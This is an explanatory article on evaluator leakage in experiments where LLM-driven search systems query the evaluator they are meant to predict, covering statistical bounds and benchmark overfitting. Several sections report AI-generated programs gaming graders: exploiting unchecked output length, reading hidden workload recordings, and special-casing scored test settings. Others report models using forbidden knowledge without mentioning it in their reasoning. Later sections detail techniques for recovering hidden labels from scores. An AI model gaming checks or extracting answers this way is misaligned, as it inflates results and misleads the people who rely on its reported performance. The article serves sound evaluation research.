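# Evaluator leakage when a generating program can query the evaluator it is supposed to predict

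## What does it mean for a program to predict an evaluator's result?

Evaluator leakage is a flaw in experiments that test whether a program can tell good proposals from bad ones in advance. One program generates the proposals and a separate procedure scores them. If information about the scores reaches the program before it has settled on its proposals, a high success rate no longer shows that it can judge proposals in advance, since it may only have kept those that had already scored well. The problem is common with large language models, which are trained on text to produce text and code, because a system built around one can write thousands of proposals and receive a score after each.

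The *generator* is the program, model or agent that proposes *candidates*, which may be programs, trained models, answers or designs. (An agent is a language model with tools that let it run code or open files by itself.) The *evaluator* is the procedure that scores a candidate, or passes or fails it, together with the data it uses. The *outcome* is the evaluator's result for a given candidate. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) expresses this arrangement in symbols. A candidate is a program x, the evaluator E turns it into a number E(x), and the generator looks for an x with a high E(x) within a budget of evaluations.

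A *held-out set* is data that the experimenter keeps from the generator and uses to score its candidates. A *query* is any request whose answer depends on the evaluator's hidden data or results, such as submitting a candidate to get its score or opening a log file that lists the failed tests. A candidate or query is *adaptive* if the generator chose it based on earlier outcomes. For example, the last of twenty candidates is adaptive if the generator wrote it after reading the scores of the first nineteen, but not if it wrote all twenty in advance and submitted them together.

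### A pool in which one program in ten would pass

Suppose an experimenter has a large pool of programs written to calculate the postage on a parcel. A hidden test checks programs against a list of parcels with the correct prices, and 10% of the pool would pass. The generator may read the code of every program, and it nominates those it expects to pass. The experimenter wants to know whether the nominated programs pass at a higher rate than the 10% expected from random picks.

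The experimenter knows the 10% figure from having already run the test on the whole pool, and the results are stored in a file. That file is part of the *evaluator state*, which is everything stored that depends on outcomes: hidden labels (the correct answers), cached scores, logs, random seeds, the order of the tests, and any files derived from these.

Suppose half of the nominations pass. The generator may have read the code and recognised sound programs, tried programs against the test and nominated the ones that passed, or found the file. The pass rate is the same in each case, so telling them apart requires a record of what the generator could see while it was nominating.

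### The prediction claim and the search claim

The *prediction claim* is that the generator could identify which candidates would succeed before receiving any outcomes. The *search claim* is that the generator finds a good candidate with a stated number of queries. For the postage programs, the prediction claim would be "from the code alone, this generator picks passing programs more often than chance", and the search claim would be "with fifty runs of the test, this generator finds a program that passes". Both claims are worth testing, and a generator could be good at one task and poor at the other.

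To support the prediction claim, the experimenter has to fix the nominations before any outcome from the pool reaches the generator, and has to know the chance rate. The cleanest arrangement is a *sealed test*, a held-out set that the experimenter opens once, after fixing every candidate and prediction. The generator may know the rules of the test and may have learned from the results of other programs, if those programs are outside the pool and the experimenter states what they were.

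*Towards good validation metrics for generative models in offline model-based optimisation* (Beckham, Piché and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting of this kind. The aim is to produce designs with high scores, such as proteins that bind strongly to a receptor, where the true score comes from making the protein and testing it in a laboratory. The generator learns from a fixed collection of scored designs and cannot obtain more. Beckham and colleagues train on the designs that score below a threshold and hold back the higher-scoring ones for validation. A model that assigns high probability to the held-out designs has extrapolated beyond its training data. But they use the validation designs to choose between trained models, so the chosen model's validation result has already influenced its selection, and the designs it generates must still be tested against the true score.

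A search claim allows the generator to query the evaluator but requires an accurate count of the queries. The experimenter should keep a *transcript*, a full record of queries and answers, and compare the generator with another method on the same budget. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, for example, count every submitted program against the budget, including those that crash or time out. Without such a count, a generator that found a passing program may simply have tried most of the pool.

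Some systems mix the two. In AgentDiscover, the agent must record a predicted score before each submission, and the reply shows the prediction beside the actual score. Each prediction comes before its own outcome but after the outcomes of earlier candidates. Such a record can support a narrower claim about how well the agent predicts the next score after seeing the previous ones, but it cannot show what the agent would have known at the start.

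### When a high score is itself the goal

A search can legitimately query its evaluator. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system used on open problems in mathematics. The user supplies an evaluator and a simple starting program. At each step, FunSearch draws two earlier programs from its database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in the language model's prompt in order of score. The model writes a new version, and the evaluator runs it. If it works, FunSearch adds it to the database with its score. After the first few steps, practically every candidate is therefore adaptive.

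One of the problems, the cap set problem, is to find the largest collection of lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position. Addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. For n = 8, FunSearch found a collection of 512 lists, larger than any previously known. It took on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only four of 140 runs reached 512.

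None of this counts against the result, which can be checked without knowing how FunSearch arrived at the collection or how many scores it saw on the way. For any two lists, exactly one third list would complete a forbidden triple, so a sceptic can check that this third list is missing for each of the collection's 130,816 pairs. The success rate of four runs in 140 matters for a claim about search, since it shows how many runs a success takes. The result doesn't support a claim about prediction, because nobody asked the language model to say, before the evaluator ran, which of its million programs would do well.

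AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, works in the same way on whole files of code. Its prompts contain earlier programs, their scores and the results of running them (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier general method, from 1969, needed 49. The evaluator rounded every entry of a proposed procedure to the nearest whole or half number, to rule out procedures that were only approximately correct. AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a later trial on 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most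 cases and improved on it in several.

For the cap set, the matrix procedure and the 593 spheres, the score is exact. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes the score e that a system optimises from the true quality q that its users care about, and defines the gap as their absolute difference. The size of a valid cap set is both e and q, so the gap stays zero however long the system searches. Akhbari also separates what a system proposes before it receives any score from how faithfully the evaluator scores it, and points out that a leaderboard doesn't show whether a gain came from the search or from the evaluator.

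### When the score stands in for unseen data

The gap is not zero in the same FunSearch paper's work on online bin packing. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule chooses a bin for each, aiming to use few bins. The evaluator can only score a rule on particular sequences, while the user wants a rule that works on new ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore ran the search on one set of generated sequences and then tested the resulting rule on four standard datasets, OR1 to OR4. On OR1 the rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for best fit, a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. On OR4, which has longer sequences than any in the search, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. These results are evidence of how the rule performs on new sequences because the search did not use the four datasets.

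Novikov and colleagues took similar care with two engineering tasks at Google. The first was to find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in data centres. AlphaEvolve received scores from a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the team then tested the finished rule in simulation on recent workloads that the search had not used. In service, the rule recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which is stronger evidence than either simulation. The second task was to find a rule for splitting up large matrix calculations on Google's chips. The team used half of the calculation sizes collected from users to guide the search and the other half as a test. The reported 23% speed-up is an average over all the calculations, so it does not show how the rule performed on the test half alone.

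AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), customers write the evaluator and run it on their own machines, so they decide what a score stands for. The product's documentation treats the two situations differently. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* lists direct measurement and exact calculation as ways to score a candidate, but recommends out-of-sample validation (a test on separate data) for machine-learning pipelines and for tuning the software around an agent. A companion page, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, calls for a strict split between training and validation data when the target is a model's quality, and for rechecking the winning candidates on the held-out set.

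Data can be held out from one program and not from another, so an experimenter can follow this advice and still get the claim wrong. The Google Cloud community tutorial *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* uses AlphaEvolve to search for good settings for fine-tuning a small language model, guided by that model's error on a held-out split. The small model never trains on the split, but AlphaEvolve queries it with every candidate and receives an error figure in return. The winning candidate's error is a fair basis for choosing between settings, but it is suspect as an estimate of the error on new data. That estimate requires a further set whose scores were never used in the search.

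### Contamination and gaming

*Evaluator leakage* is information about outcomes reaching the generator before its candidates or predictions are fixed. Two other faults often appear alongside it.

Contamination usually means that a model's training set included test data, so it happens before the experiment begins, whereas evaluator leakage typically happens while the generator is running. The two overlap when the training text included the answers that the evaluator marks against, because the generator then has information about outcomes from the start. (Training text with only the test questions reveals much less.) They also overlap when a model looks up published answers during a test. NIST's *Background*, a page from the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models doing this, and that their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that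 hosts many of the tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a companion piece by Hamin and Edelman from the same agency, classifies such cases as "solution contamination", a broader use of the word than usual that includes much of what counts here as leakage.

A program can earn a score without doing the task by exploiting a gap in the scoring rule, which requires no hidden information. Hamin and Edelman call this "grader gaming". Farahbakhsh and colleagues found an example in a task that asks for a cleaned-up version of a noisy signal. The evaluator didn't check the length of the output, and a candidate that returned just two data points scored 0.9259. Once they added a length check, the best score they obtained was 0.7948. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit what they call a "leaky verifier", for example one that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold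 everywhere. By "leaky" they mean that the verifier let bad candidates through, not that it revealed hidden outcomes. Both cases needed a stricter check, and better secrecy would not have helped. Google Cloud tells users to give programs that fail verification a large penalty, such as a score of −10,000.

Gaming and leakage coincide when a program uses hidden data as its shortcut. In another task in the AgentDiscover study, the evaluator uses the next recorded workload to score a candidate's plan for distributing work. The candidate is supposed to anticipate that workload, but some candidates obtained the recording, and their scores rose. This was gaming because they skipped the task, and it was also leakage because they used the evaluator's hidden data to do so.

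## Why does access to the evaluator invalidate the test?

Suppose the experimenter with the pool of postage programs asks for one nomination per trial. A generator with no skill picks a program at random and succeeds with probability p = 10%. If it can first run the hidden test on up to k randomly chosen programs and submit the first that passes, it fails only when all k fail, so its success rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten checks raise the rate to 65% and fifty raise it to 99.5%, although the generator still cannot tell a good program from a bad one without running the test.

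Another generator has some skill, and 15% of its picks pass. The table compares the two generators given the same number of checks. Checking a single candidate, with no chance to try another, is no better than nominating one without checking.

| Checks allowed (k) | No skill (p = 0.10) | Some skill (p = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 19% | 28% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.97% |

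Two checks are enough for the unskilled generator to overtake a skilled one that has no access. Access can also hide a real difference. With fifty checks each, the two generators are half a percentage point apart, and in 100 trials of each the experimenter should expect fewer than one failure in total, which is far too few to show which generator is better.

Language models show the same growth on real problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, produced at least one correct solution to 82.9% of a standard set of mathematics problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. These figures assume a perfect checker that picks out the correct attempt. When a majority vote or a learned scoring model chose instead, the results fell further behind these figures as the number of attempts grew, so success depended increasingly on the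 checker.

### When scores are noisy

Many evaluators estimate quality from a limited sample, so the best score is partly luck. If 100 classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes) decide by coin flip and are all tested on the same 1,000 items, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the observed scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above 50%, or about 54%. On new items, the expected accuracy of the top-scoring classifier is still 50%.

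In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this effect on 2,047 datasets by running each analysis twice, once correctly and once with a deliberate leak. Roth scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Choosing among models by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. Choosing the best of ten random seeds for the same model raised it by 0.045, even though no seed was really better than another. The gain from choosing seeds vanished in datasets of about 5,000 rows, but some of the gain from choosing models remained at 100,000 rows because some models really were better.

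### The bound for candidates fixed in advance

Selection of this kind is easy to correct for if the experimenter knows the full list of candidates and fixed it before drawing the test items. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single candidate. If the n test items are independent random draws, the chance that the candidate's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The union bound extends this to a list, since the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, combine the two. For k candidates fixed in advance, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

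2k·exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 items and a 5% risk of error, the margin is 4.3 points for one candidate, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. The coin-flip classifier that scored 54% is well within the margin for 100 candidates, so its score is no evidence of skill. The number of items needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

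The step that applies Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate is invalid for adaptive candidates. It requires a candidate chosen independently of the test items, and a candidate written in response to earlier scores depends on those items. Suppose the generator has learned the correct answers to all 1,000 test items (with enough queries, it can work out many of them from scores alone). It submits a program that looks up those answers and guesses on everything else. The program scores 100% on the test and about 50% on new items. This gap is certain, whereas Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of such a gap at no more than 2·exp(−500) for a program fixed in advance.

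The inequality guarantees that, for any given candidate, most samples of items would give it an accurate score. But no sample can give every possible candidate an accurate score, because for any sample there is a possible program that has memorised it. A generator that receives scores can use them to move towards such programs.

The union bound still holds, but it must cover many more candidates. Gallego (2026) gives a proof of this kind in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, and Blum and Hardt use a similar one. If the generator's random choices are fixed and the evaluator answers each query with only "pass" or "fail", there are at most 2^k possible histories after k answers, and each history determines the next candidate. Someone could therefore write out the whole tree of possible candidates before drawing the test items. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each candidate in the tree, and the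 union bound then covers all of them, at most 2^(k+1) in Gallego's count. For 100 answers and 1,000 items, the margin grows from 6.4 points to about 19.

Fresh data avoids this problem. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a union bound to self-modifying agents, and its guarantee holds only if the experimenter freezes each modification before collecting a new sample to test it on.

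### An accuracy of 63% on random labels

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how large the error can be with a procedure that looks careful. They generated a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each. Each example had 10,000 random numerical attributes and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flip. The attributes cannot predict the label, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%.

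The simulated analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in the training set, then checked the correlation in the held-out set. The analyst kept an attribute only if both correlations had the same sign and were at least one standard deviation from zero. From these, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them into a classifier that weighted them equally. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs.

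The 13 points come from how the analyst selected the attributes. By chance, about a third of the 10,000 attributes clear the threshold in the training set, and about a sixth of those clear it in the same direction in the held-out set, which leaves roughly 500. A typical one of these would classify about 50.6% of the held-out examples correctly on its own. But each does slightly better than chance on these examples, because the analyst discarded those that did not. When the classifier adds up 500 attributes, the small advantages accumulate faster than the noise, and accuracy reaches about 63%.

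If 10,000 classifiers are fixed in advance and scored on 10,000 held-out examples, the union bound puts every score within 2.5 points of its true value with 95% probability. The analyst's score was off by five times that margin after a single round of adaptation. According to Dwork and colleagues, cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into training and test parts, would not have helped because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the result. Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each answer reveals about the held-out set.

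Searches run by language models also accept changes that do not help. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. In one arm, which ran for 200 rounds, the system kept the change with the largest gain on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement or made the program worse on separate data.

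The search was still worth running, since the final programs were 7.04 points better than the starting one on the separate data, although the reused set overstated that gain by 0.43 points. The experiment does not show how many of the 75 errors came from adaptation, because picking the best of eight and testing for 200 rounds would produce errors even with fresh data. A stricter rule that corrected only for selection and repetition made no false promotions, but it accepted only 1.3 changes per run.

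### "The generator never used its access"

An experimenter may concede that the generator could access the results but argue that it did not use them. Exposure and use do differ, and in *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much they can differ, using 2,048 new programming tasks with four options each. The right option was arbitrary, so a model could not work it out from the task. Singh used two language models and two programming languages. For each pairing of model and programming language, Singh trained two copies of the model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks.

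A copy scored about 25%, which is chance, on tasks whose answers it had not seen, and between 28% and 36% on tasks whose answers it had seen. Exposure raised the score in all four combinations, by 3.2 to 10.7 points, but most answers were still wrong. Proof of exposure is therefore not enough to determine how much of a score is due to it, though an experimenter who claims that exposure had no effect also needs evidence.

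A complete transcript with no queries, together with a log showing that the generator never opened the results file, would be good evidence that access did not affect the result. A transcript with only a few queries is not enough. Suppose a generator picks programs at random, each with a 10% chance of passing, and may run fifty checks. If its first program passes, it submits that program after one query. The trial looks like a correct prediction, since the generator would have chosen the same program without access. But if the program had failed, the generator would have tried another, and over many trials it succeeds 99.5% of the time. Its skill at prediction should be measured only by how often its first choice passes, which is 10% of the time.

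### "The generator was told not to use it"

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can set aside what they know when instructed to. The study gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events had occurred before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably read the results. Others occurred after all the training data ended. If the models had complied fully, they should have done equally well on both groups. The instruction removed 48% of their advantage on the older questions.

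To check whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about late 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered but GPT-5.1's did not. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 against 0.21.

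Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Models trained to reason at length made no reference to forbidden knowledge in 98.8% of their reasoning texts, yet they had a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier scale).

An instruction may work better when the results are in a file, which a model can leave unopened, than when the model already knows them. Even then, a program can follow the instruction's wording but defeat its purpose. In Gallego's searches for fast graphics-chip programs, one task description forbade hard-coding the test settings. The winning program read the setting while running, as required, but switched to a specially tuned route if the setting was one used for scoring. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the scored settings and 10% slower on the held-out one.

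### "Both sides had the same access"

A leak can distort a comparison between two generators even when it is open to both, because it cancels out only if it adds the same amount to each score. In the table of postage programs, the skilled generator's lead of 5 points grows to 15 with ten checks and shrinks to half a point with fifty.

Access to the evaluator can also reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose generator A has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while generator B always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, B leads by 40% to 30%. With ten attempts and a checker to pick out a success, A reaches 97% and B remains at 40%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of models trained on problems with checkable answers, reports success rates for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts because training can raise the one-attempt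 rate while lowering the 256-attempt rate.

Removing a shared data leak reversed a conclusion in *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), which compares models that rank sources for AI search engines. In the original analysis, the same search question could appear in both the training data and the test data if users had asked it on more than one engine. A model that used only simple text patterns came within 0.04 of the full model, so the full model's extra features seemed unnecessary. When each question appeared in only the training data or only the test data, the gap was 0.16.

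The leak had helped every fitted model, but by very different amounts. A simple linear model's score fell from 0.401 to 0.379 after the correction. The score of a model that could not see the search question fell from 0.485 to 0.065, which suggests that it had mostly memorised which sources did well. This leak came from how the data was split, not from queries during a search, but either kind can distort comparisons by helping some models more than others.

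### Would the candidates have been different?

All three defences concern what happened in one particular run, but the test's validity also depends on whether the generator would have proposed different candidates if the outcomes had been different. If it would have proposed the same ones, the candidates were independent of the outcomes, and the chance rate and Hoeffding's inequality apply as usual. Otherwise, they no longer apply in their simple form. The generator that stopped after one successful check fails this criterion, because a failed check would have changed its submission.

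The criterion comes from statistics. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The researcher sees the pattern among men, tests it there and finds it statistically significant. If the pattern had appeared among women, the same theory would have justified testing women instead. The researcher ran one test and reported it honestly, but the significance level is valid only if the choice of test did not depend on the data, and here it did. Gelman gives the same reply in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) to researchers who say that they made only one comparison.

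An experimenter can often rerun a program with different data, which is impossible with a human researcher. In the postage example, the experimenter could shuffle the passes and failures in the results file and restart the generator with the same random seed. Its nominations would change if it relies on the file and stay the same if it only reads code.

Gallego made a similar comparison after three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out settings. Four winning programs contained special code paths for those settings. Gallego repeated the searches with and without the disclosure, changing nothing else, and all four code paths disappeared without it. In one case, speed on the held-out setting fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting program. But the overall pass rate on held-out settings hardly moved, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed the leak. Each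 search ran only once per condition, so the individual figures may partly reflect chance.

The criterion applies to the whole procedure, including the people who run it. If an experimenter restarts the generator whenever the scores look poor and reports only the last run, the reported candidates depend on the outcomes even if the generator never received a score.

Failing the criterion removes the usual guarantee but does not prove that a score is too high. The actual error may be small. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites several studies in which reused benchmarks were less misleading than the worst-case theory allows.

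## How much can a generator learn from scores alone?

A generator can work out every hidden answer from scores alone if the scores are exact and it can request enough of them. Experimenters often hide the correct answers and return only a score because they assume a single number reveals little about them.

### Recovering every label

Suppose a test has n items, each with a hidden label of "yes" or "no", and the evaluator returns the exact fraction of correct predictions. The generator first predicts "no" for every item. It then changes the first prediction to "yes" and submits the list again. The score rises by 1/n if the first label is "yes" and falls by 1/n if it is "no". Repeating this for each item reveals all n labels in n + 1 queries, or 1,001 queries for 1,000 items. The generator does not need to understand the task. Anthropic's automated research agents have also recovered labels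 from scores.

Changing one prediction at a time is an inefficient way to learn from scores. Each score after the first has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. In general, a score on n items has n + 1 possible values, from none correct to all correct, so it could carry up to log2(n + 1) bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 items.

Each score can take at most n + 1 values, so k queries can produce at most (n + 1)^k different sequences of scores. To be sure of recovering the labels, the generator needs a different sequence for each of the 2^n ways of labelling the n items. Any method therefore needs at least n/log2(n + 1) queries, or about 100 for 1,000 items.

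Since 1960, mathematicians have studied how close a method can come to this minimum through a puzzle about counterfeit coins. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (Martinsson, 2022) recounts the puzzle, in which genuine coins weigh 10 grams, counterfeits weigh 9, and the solver must find every counterfeit among n coins with as few weighings as possible on an accurate scale. Weighing a group of coins shows how many of them are counterfeit. Similarly, once a generator knows the score for predicting "no" everywhere, it can find how many items in a group have the label "yes" by predicting "yes" for that group and "no" for the rest.

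If the solver must choose all the weighings in advance, it needs about 2n/log2(n) of them for large n, roughly twice the minimum from counting. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space*, applies the coin results to a problem about distances between sets and explains the factor of two. When the labels are random, the number of "yes" labels in a group almost always falls within a range on the order of √n wide, so most of the n + 1 possible answers hardly ever occur, and a typical answer carries only about half of log2(n) bits.

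If the generator fixes all its queries in advance, Kjos-Hanssen's formula gives a minimum of about 180 for 1,000 items. A construction by Lindström, published in the 1960s, finds the counterfeits among 1,024 coins in 255 weighings. A generator could therefore recover 1,024 labels from 256 scores, including the score for predicting "no" for every item. It might need fewer if it chose each query after seeing the earlier scores, but Martinsson describes the size of that reduction as an open question.

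### Scores that carry more detail

Some scores, such as log-loss, reveal more per query than accuracy does. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a candidate gave to each item's correct label. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three classes. A contestant gives the first item probabilities of e^−2 and e^−1 for the first two classes, gives the second item e^−8 and e^−4, and assigns each item's remaining probability to the third class. If the reported log-loss is 3, the two items' losses add up to 6. The only way to get 6 is 2 + 4, so the first item belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2.

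Whitehill used this method in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The task was to sort 512 medical scans into three categories, and the site reported the log-loss on all 512 up to five times a day. In each query, Whitehill assigned distinctive probabilities to a few scans and equal probabilities to the others whose labels were still unknown. A computer search then found the only labelling of those few scans that fitted the score.

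Most queries covered six scans. Six three-way labels have 729 possible combinations, so each of these queries yielded about 9.5 bits. An accuracy score on 512 items can carry at most 9.0 bits. Whitehill could not extend the method to seven scans, because some possible scores were then too close to tell apart.

Whitehill used the scores from fewer than 100 queries to infer all 512 labels, and so reached a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier. The entry came 225th in the final ranking, which included many scans that had never contributed to the reported scores.

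AUC, the ranking measure in Roth's study, can also reveal labels. In an example from *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015), a contestant estimates the probability that each of four items is positive as 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the first and third items must be positive and the other two negative, since no other labelling gives that value. The contestant would have learned less from an AUC of 1, because three labellings produce it.

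### Raising a score with random guesses

A generator with too few queries to recover all the labels can still raise its score. Blum and Hardt describe a method for n yes-or-no labels that starts from random guesses:

1. Write k lists of n random guesses.
2. Submit each list and record its score.
3. Discard every list that got fewer than half of the labels right.
4. For each item, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

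Suppose there are 4,000 labels and 500 random lists. The lists' scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. About 250 lists remain after the third step, with an average score of 50.6%. Each remaining list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any one item, so a majority vote of these lists is right about 58% of the time. The best single list of the 500 would score only about 52.4%.

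Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability at least two-thirds, the gain over 50% is at least of the order of √(k/n). The gain is small, but a generator can double it by submitting four times as many lists.

They also simulated the method with 12,000 random labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the reported score. The method did not require knowing which 4,000. As the number of submissions grew, the majority vote's reported score rose well above chance. Its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%, because those labels had not affected which lists were kept.

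The generator can write all k lists before it sees any score, so only the final list depends on the scores. A rule against revising candidates during a run would not prevent this overfitting if the generator sees the scores before its last submission. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows this more generally, with methods that fix every query in advance and achieve the largest possible gains up to logarithmic factors.

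Acharya and Suresh divide the items into groups and give every item in a group the same prediction. A simple version for yes-or-no labels extends the method of changing one prediction at a time. The generator starts with "no" for every item, then switches one block of eight predictions at a time to "yes", keeping each change only if the score rises. With 4,000 items there are 500 blocks, and after trying each one the generator should have about 64% of the labels right. Many ordinary searches use the same procedure. Here the score rises by 14 points even though the generator proposes changes without knowing anything about the labels.

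The evaluator may hide the test items and accept only programs, so that the generator cannot submit a list of guesses. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that voting methods still work. Each submitted program can calculate an arbitrary label from each item it receives, and the final program recalculates the earlier programs' labels and takes a vote. They also note that such a vote resembles standard techniques for combining models, so even a generator not designed to exploit the evaluator could produce a similar effect by merging its best-scoring candidates.

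Overfitting is slower when each item has many possible labels. If there are m equally likely labels and the generator can make only a few queries, the largest possible gain is on the order of √(k/(mn)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of queries needed for a given gain therefore grows in proportion to m.

Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit ImageNet, an image-recognition test with 50,000 images and 1,000 labels, starting from the predictions of a standard model with about 75% accuracy. Their most effective method considered only the two labels the model rated most likely for each image, which made the problem close to a yes-or-no one. It raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. They suspect an honest researcher would be less likely to stumble on such an elaborate method.

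### Why rounding the score does not help

When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle rounded scores to about five decimal places, partly to limit overfitting. Their result shows that the rounding has almost no effect. The majority-vote method works as long as each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact score, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Rounding to five decimal places stays within that margin for tests with up to ten billion labels.

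The method tolerates rounding because it uses only one bit of each score, whether the list did better or worse than 50%, and it still works when some of these bits are wrong. Random lists typically differ from 50% by about 1/(2√n). Rounding much more finely than that leaves nearly every list on the correct side of 50%, and rounding to about 1/√n still separates the best lists from the worst.

Coarser rounding would weaken the method, but with 4,000 labels it would also hide real improvements of one or two points, the kind a search is often meant to find. Another option is to release a score only when a candidate clearly beats the best so far, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does. But Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues found in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016) that even this allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

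### A limit based on the length of the transcript

These methods show what a generator can do with particular kinds of score. An experimenter also needs a limit on what any generator can learn, including one whose method nobody has thought of. The number of transcripts the generator could have received provides such a limit.

Dwork and colleagues give a general form of the earlier argument about pass-or-fail answers, which covers answers of any kind. Let |M| be the number of possible transcripts. Each leads to one final candidate, so the bound for a list fixed in advance applies with |M| in place of k, and the chance that the final candidate's score is off by more than ε is at most 2|M|·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a chosen risk δ and solving for ε gives the limit, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* states as a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final candidate's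 score differs from its true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n)).

The table applies this to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no items and a 5% risk of error.

| What the generator received | Possible transcripts | Bits | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one candidate fixed in advance) | 1 | 0 | 1.4 points |
| 50 one-bit answers | 2^50 | 50 | 4.4 points |
| 50 scores to three decimals | 1,001^50 | 498 | 13.2 points |
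| 50 exact scores | 10,001^50 | 664 | 15.2 points |
| The file of correct labels | 2^10,000 | 10,000 | 59 points |

For long transcripts, the limit is roughly 0.59·√(b/n), where b is the number of bits and n is the size of the test set, so making the test set four times as large halves the limit. Returning one bit instead of three decimals reduces the limit by two-thirds. Returning three decimals instead of the exact score makes little difference, because a three-decimal score still carries about 10 bits. The setting in the last row gives no protection, since a generator that has the labels can score 100% regardless of its true accuracy.

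### What the limit assumes

The limit holds only if the transcript is the only way the test data can influence the final candidate. If an error message names a failed item, or the generator can see how long each evaluation took, the experimenter must include those details when counting possible transcripts. If a person looks at the results and decides when to stop the run, that decision must be counted too. The count does not cover test answers in a model's training data.

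The items must also be independent draws from the population the experimenter cares about, and the score must be an average of per-item results between 0 and 1. Accuracy meets the second condition. AUC is not an average over single items, and log-loss can exceed 1, so both need an inequality other than Hoeffding's. The generator may make random choices, as long as they do not depend on the test items.

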